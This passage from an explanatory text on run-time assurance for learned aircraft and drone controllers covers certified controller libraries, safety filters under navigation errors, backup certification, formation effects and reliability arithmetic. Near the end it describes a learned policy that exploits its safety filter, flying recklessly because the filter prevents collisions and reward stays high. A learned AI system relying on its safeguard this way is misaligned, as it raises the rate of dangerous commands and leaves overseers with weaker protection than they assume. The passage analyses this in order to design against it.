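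Another option is to let the policy choose only from a library of controllers that engineers have already certified. A safe controller can still be dangerous if the policy selects it in the wrong state. In the earlier example, a wingman 90 metres behind its lead could escape with an immediate turn but not by braking. Each controller therefore needs a set of safe states that the aircraft is proven never to leave while that controller is in use, and the policy may select the controller only from inside that set. The policy always has a safe choice, because the aircraft is still inside the set for the controller already in use, but the policy can't perform any manoeuvre that is missing from the library.

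Engineers can also build a safety net, which uses the network's command wherever an offline check has approved it and a stored, trusted command elsewhere. The Johns Hopkins collision-avoidance network described earlier failed its check in about 163,600 small regions, or 0.7% of the total. Storing an escape command for each of them would make the combined system safe in the model and leave the network in control everywhere else. A similar table for the ten-variable rejoin would be far too large.

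### When the measurements are wrong

The calculations so far assume that the protection system knows where both aircraft are. When Dunlap and colleagues replaced the filter's simulated measurements of the quadcopter with real ones, the spacecraft crossed the 10-metre boundary, which it had not done before. It then settled near the boundary instead of continuing into the target, a useful property of barrier functions. But it had still broken the limit, and the team recommends filters that allow for disturbances.

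Such a filter uses the worst state that fits the measurements. Suppose the wingman measures 120 metres and 10 m/s, with errors of up to 5 metres and 0.5 m/s. In the worst case the true values are 115 metres and 10.5 m/s, so h is about 9.9 instead of 20. With a gain of 0.1, the wingman must then brake at 0.91 m/s² instead of 0.8. This works as long as the errors stay within their stated limits.

Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, simulated about 65 delivery drones at a time to test the effect of large satellite navigation errors. Each drone had a policy that could speed up, slow down or hold its speed, and that had been trained with accurate positions. The researchers then introduced errors of up to 60 metres in position and 2 m/s in speed, chosen to make dangerous encounters look safe.

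They compared two filters that both began by working out the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the measurements. The action filter used a barrier function to replace unsafe commands. The observation filter gave the dangerous situation to the policy as its input and let the policy choose the command. The table shows how many times per episode two drones came within 100 metres of each other:

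| Severity of the navigation errors (0 to 1) | No filter | Observation filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Average over all levels tested | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The observation filter helped greatly when navigation was bad, but it quadrupled the number of close encounters when navigation was good, because the policy then reacted to dangers that did not exist. The action filter made no measurable difference. On its most cautious setting, with good navigation, it overrode every decision without making the drones any safer.

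Zongo and Wei think this is because the barrier function looked only one second ahead, while the policy had learned to resolve conflicts over many steps. They also note that they designed the function by hand and that three possible commands allow only coarse corrections. A filter built around the wingman's braking distance should do better, but the result shows that adding a barrier function does not by itself make a policy safer.

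They suggest that an authority may still prefer the action filter because its guarantee doesn't depend on the policy. But in their simulation, close encounters continued even though the filter almost always found a command that met its condition. The condition assumed, for example, that the other drone would hold its speed for the next second, when every drone was adjusting its speed. Such a guarantee therefore needs the same scrutiny as any other proof about a model.

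No filter can allow for errors of unlimited size. Auto GCAS checks its inputs and does not intervene if a system it depends on has failed. This is sensible with a pilot on board, but on an uncrewed wingman it would leave the learned controller without a safeguard. The wingman would need a fallback, such as turning away from the formation using only its own motion sensors.

### Is the backup any easier to certify?

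A sceptic could say that run-time assurance only shifts the certification problem from the learned controller to its backup. A backup that brakes in a straight line is easy to analyse, but a wingman may be unable to fly slowly enough to stay behind its lead. Its backup then has to turn, avoid a stall and keep clear of other aircraft, which makes it a flight controller that also needs certification.

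The backup controller has a much smaller job than the policy because it only has to get the aircraft clear, not fly a good rejoin. Auto GCAS on the F-16 has a single recovery manoeuvre, and a related system for avoiding other aircraft chooses from nine. Engineers can test a few fixed manoeuvres far more thoroughly than a network that may do something different in every state.

According to one school of thought that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the backup may not need to be verified in advance. Before the policy's next command takes effect, the computer simulates the backup from the state that command would produce. If the simulated path is safe, the computer stores it and lets the policy continue. If not, the aircraft flies the last stored path. A poor backup then causes unnecessary interventions instead of collisions.

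This answers much of the objection, but the aircraft must be able to follow the stored path, and the path must end somewhere that stays safe. For a wingman, that might be a circle clear of the lead, which is safe only if the lead does not fly into it. To prevent this, the Have Leash plan has the lead fly a planned manoeuvre within stated limits, which nobody could guarantee in combat.

### Effects on other aircraft

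The filter's assumptions about the lead also affect h. If the lead may brake at 0.5 m/s², as in the earlier example, h at 120 metres is −30 instead of 20, so the filter would already be too late. Designers could assume the worst possible behaviour from any lead, but then the filter would intervene in many ordinary rejoins.

An intervention can also endanger an aircraft that was never at risk from the policy, even when the filter on the intervening aircraft does exactly what its designers proved. Suppose a second wingman flies 60 metres behind the first at the same speed, and the first wingman's filter slows it by 5 m/s. If the second brakes just as hard but starts one second later, the gap shrinks by 5 metres. With a three-second delay, it shrinks by 15 metres to 45, which breaks the 50-metre limit.

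The second wingman's filter could prevent this by keeping a longer gap, if its designers allowed for sudden braking ahead. Engineers can also design the protections together. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system that combines ground and midair collision avoidance, so it can choose a recovery that suits both. For a formation, engineers would have to prove the protection for the whole group, and adding another aircraft would require new evidence.

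### A policy that relies on its protection

How reliable the protection must be depends on how often the policy issues dangerous commands. As with the safety pilot in the earlier flight-test example, the accident rate is the rate r of dangerous commands multiplied by the probability p that the protection fails to correct one.

A policy that gives one dangerous command every ten hours needs protection that fails at most once in 100 million interventions to meet the large-aeroplane target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Showing this through tests alone would take about 300 million interventions without a failure, by the 3/n rule. If the policy gives a dangerous command only once in 10,000 hours, the protection may fail once in 100,000 interventions, and about 300,000 without a failure would be enough. Hobbs and colleagues likewise say that run-time assurance should add to confidence in the primary controller,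 not replace it.

Auto GCAS has a good primary controller to protect, since trained pilots rarely fly into the ground. Hobbs and colleagues mention a reliability of 98% for the system. If this means that it works in 49 emergencies out of 50, it saves many lives, but a policy that needed it every ten hours would still have an accident about every 500 hours.

Multiplying r by p also assumes that the two failures are unrelated. A false position reading could both cause the policy to give a dangerous command and prevent the filter from correcting it, so the accident rate could be much higher than the product. Using separate sensors for the policy and the filter would reduce this risk.

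Training with the filter on can make r worse. If the filter corrects every reckless command, the policy never collides and its reward doesn't fall. A wingman that always accelerates towards its lead and leaves the braking to the filter may arrive sooner and score higher than a careful one. It would then need the filter in every rejoin, perhaps once an hour, rather than only in rare emergencies.

Training without the filter avoids this, but the policy then never learns to work with the filter's corrections, which can hurt its performance. The inspection policy that Dunlap and colleagues trained this way missed some of the points it was meant to inspect once the filter began to intervene. A developer could instead train with the filter and reduce the reward whenever it acts, which would discourage the policy from relying on it.

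Researchers can find out how the filter affects a policy by running an ablation study, in which they remove one component at a time and compare the results. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues published one in 2023 on how run-time assurance affects the training and performance of learned agents. For the wingman, developers would train some policies with the filter and some without, then fly both kinds in simulation with the filter on and off.

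Flights with the filter on would show whether the policy and filter together are safe and still complete the rejoin. Turning the filter off would show how often each policy gives a dangerous command, which is r in the calculation. If the policies trained with the filter are safe only when it is on, the developer can retrain them or accept a much stricter limit on p.
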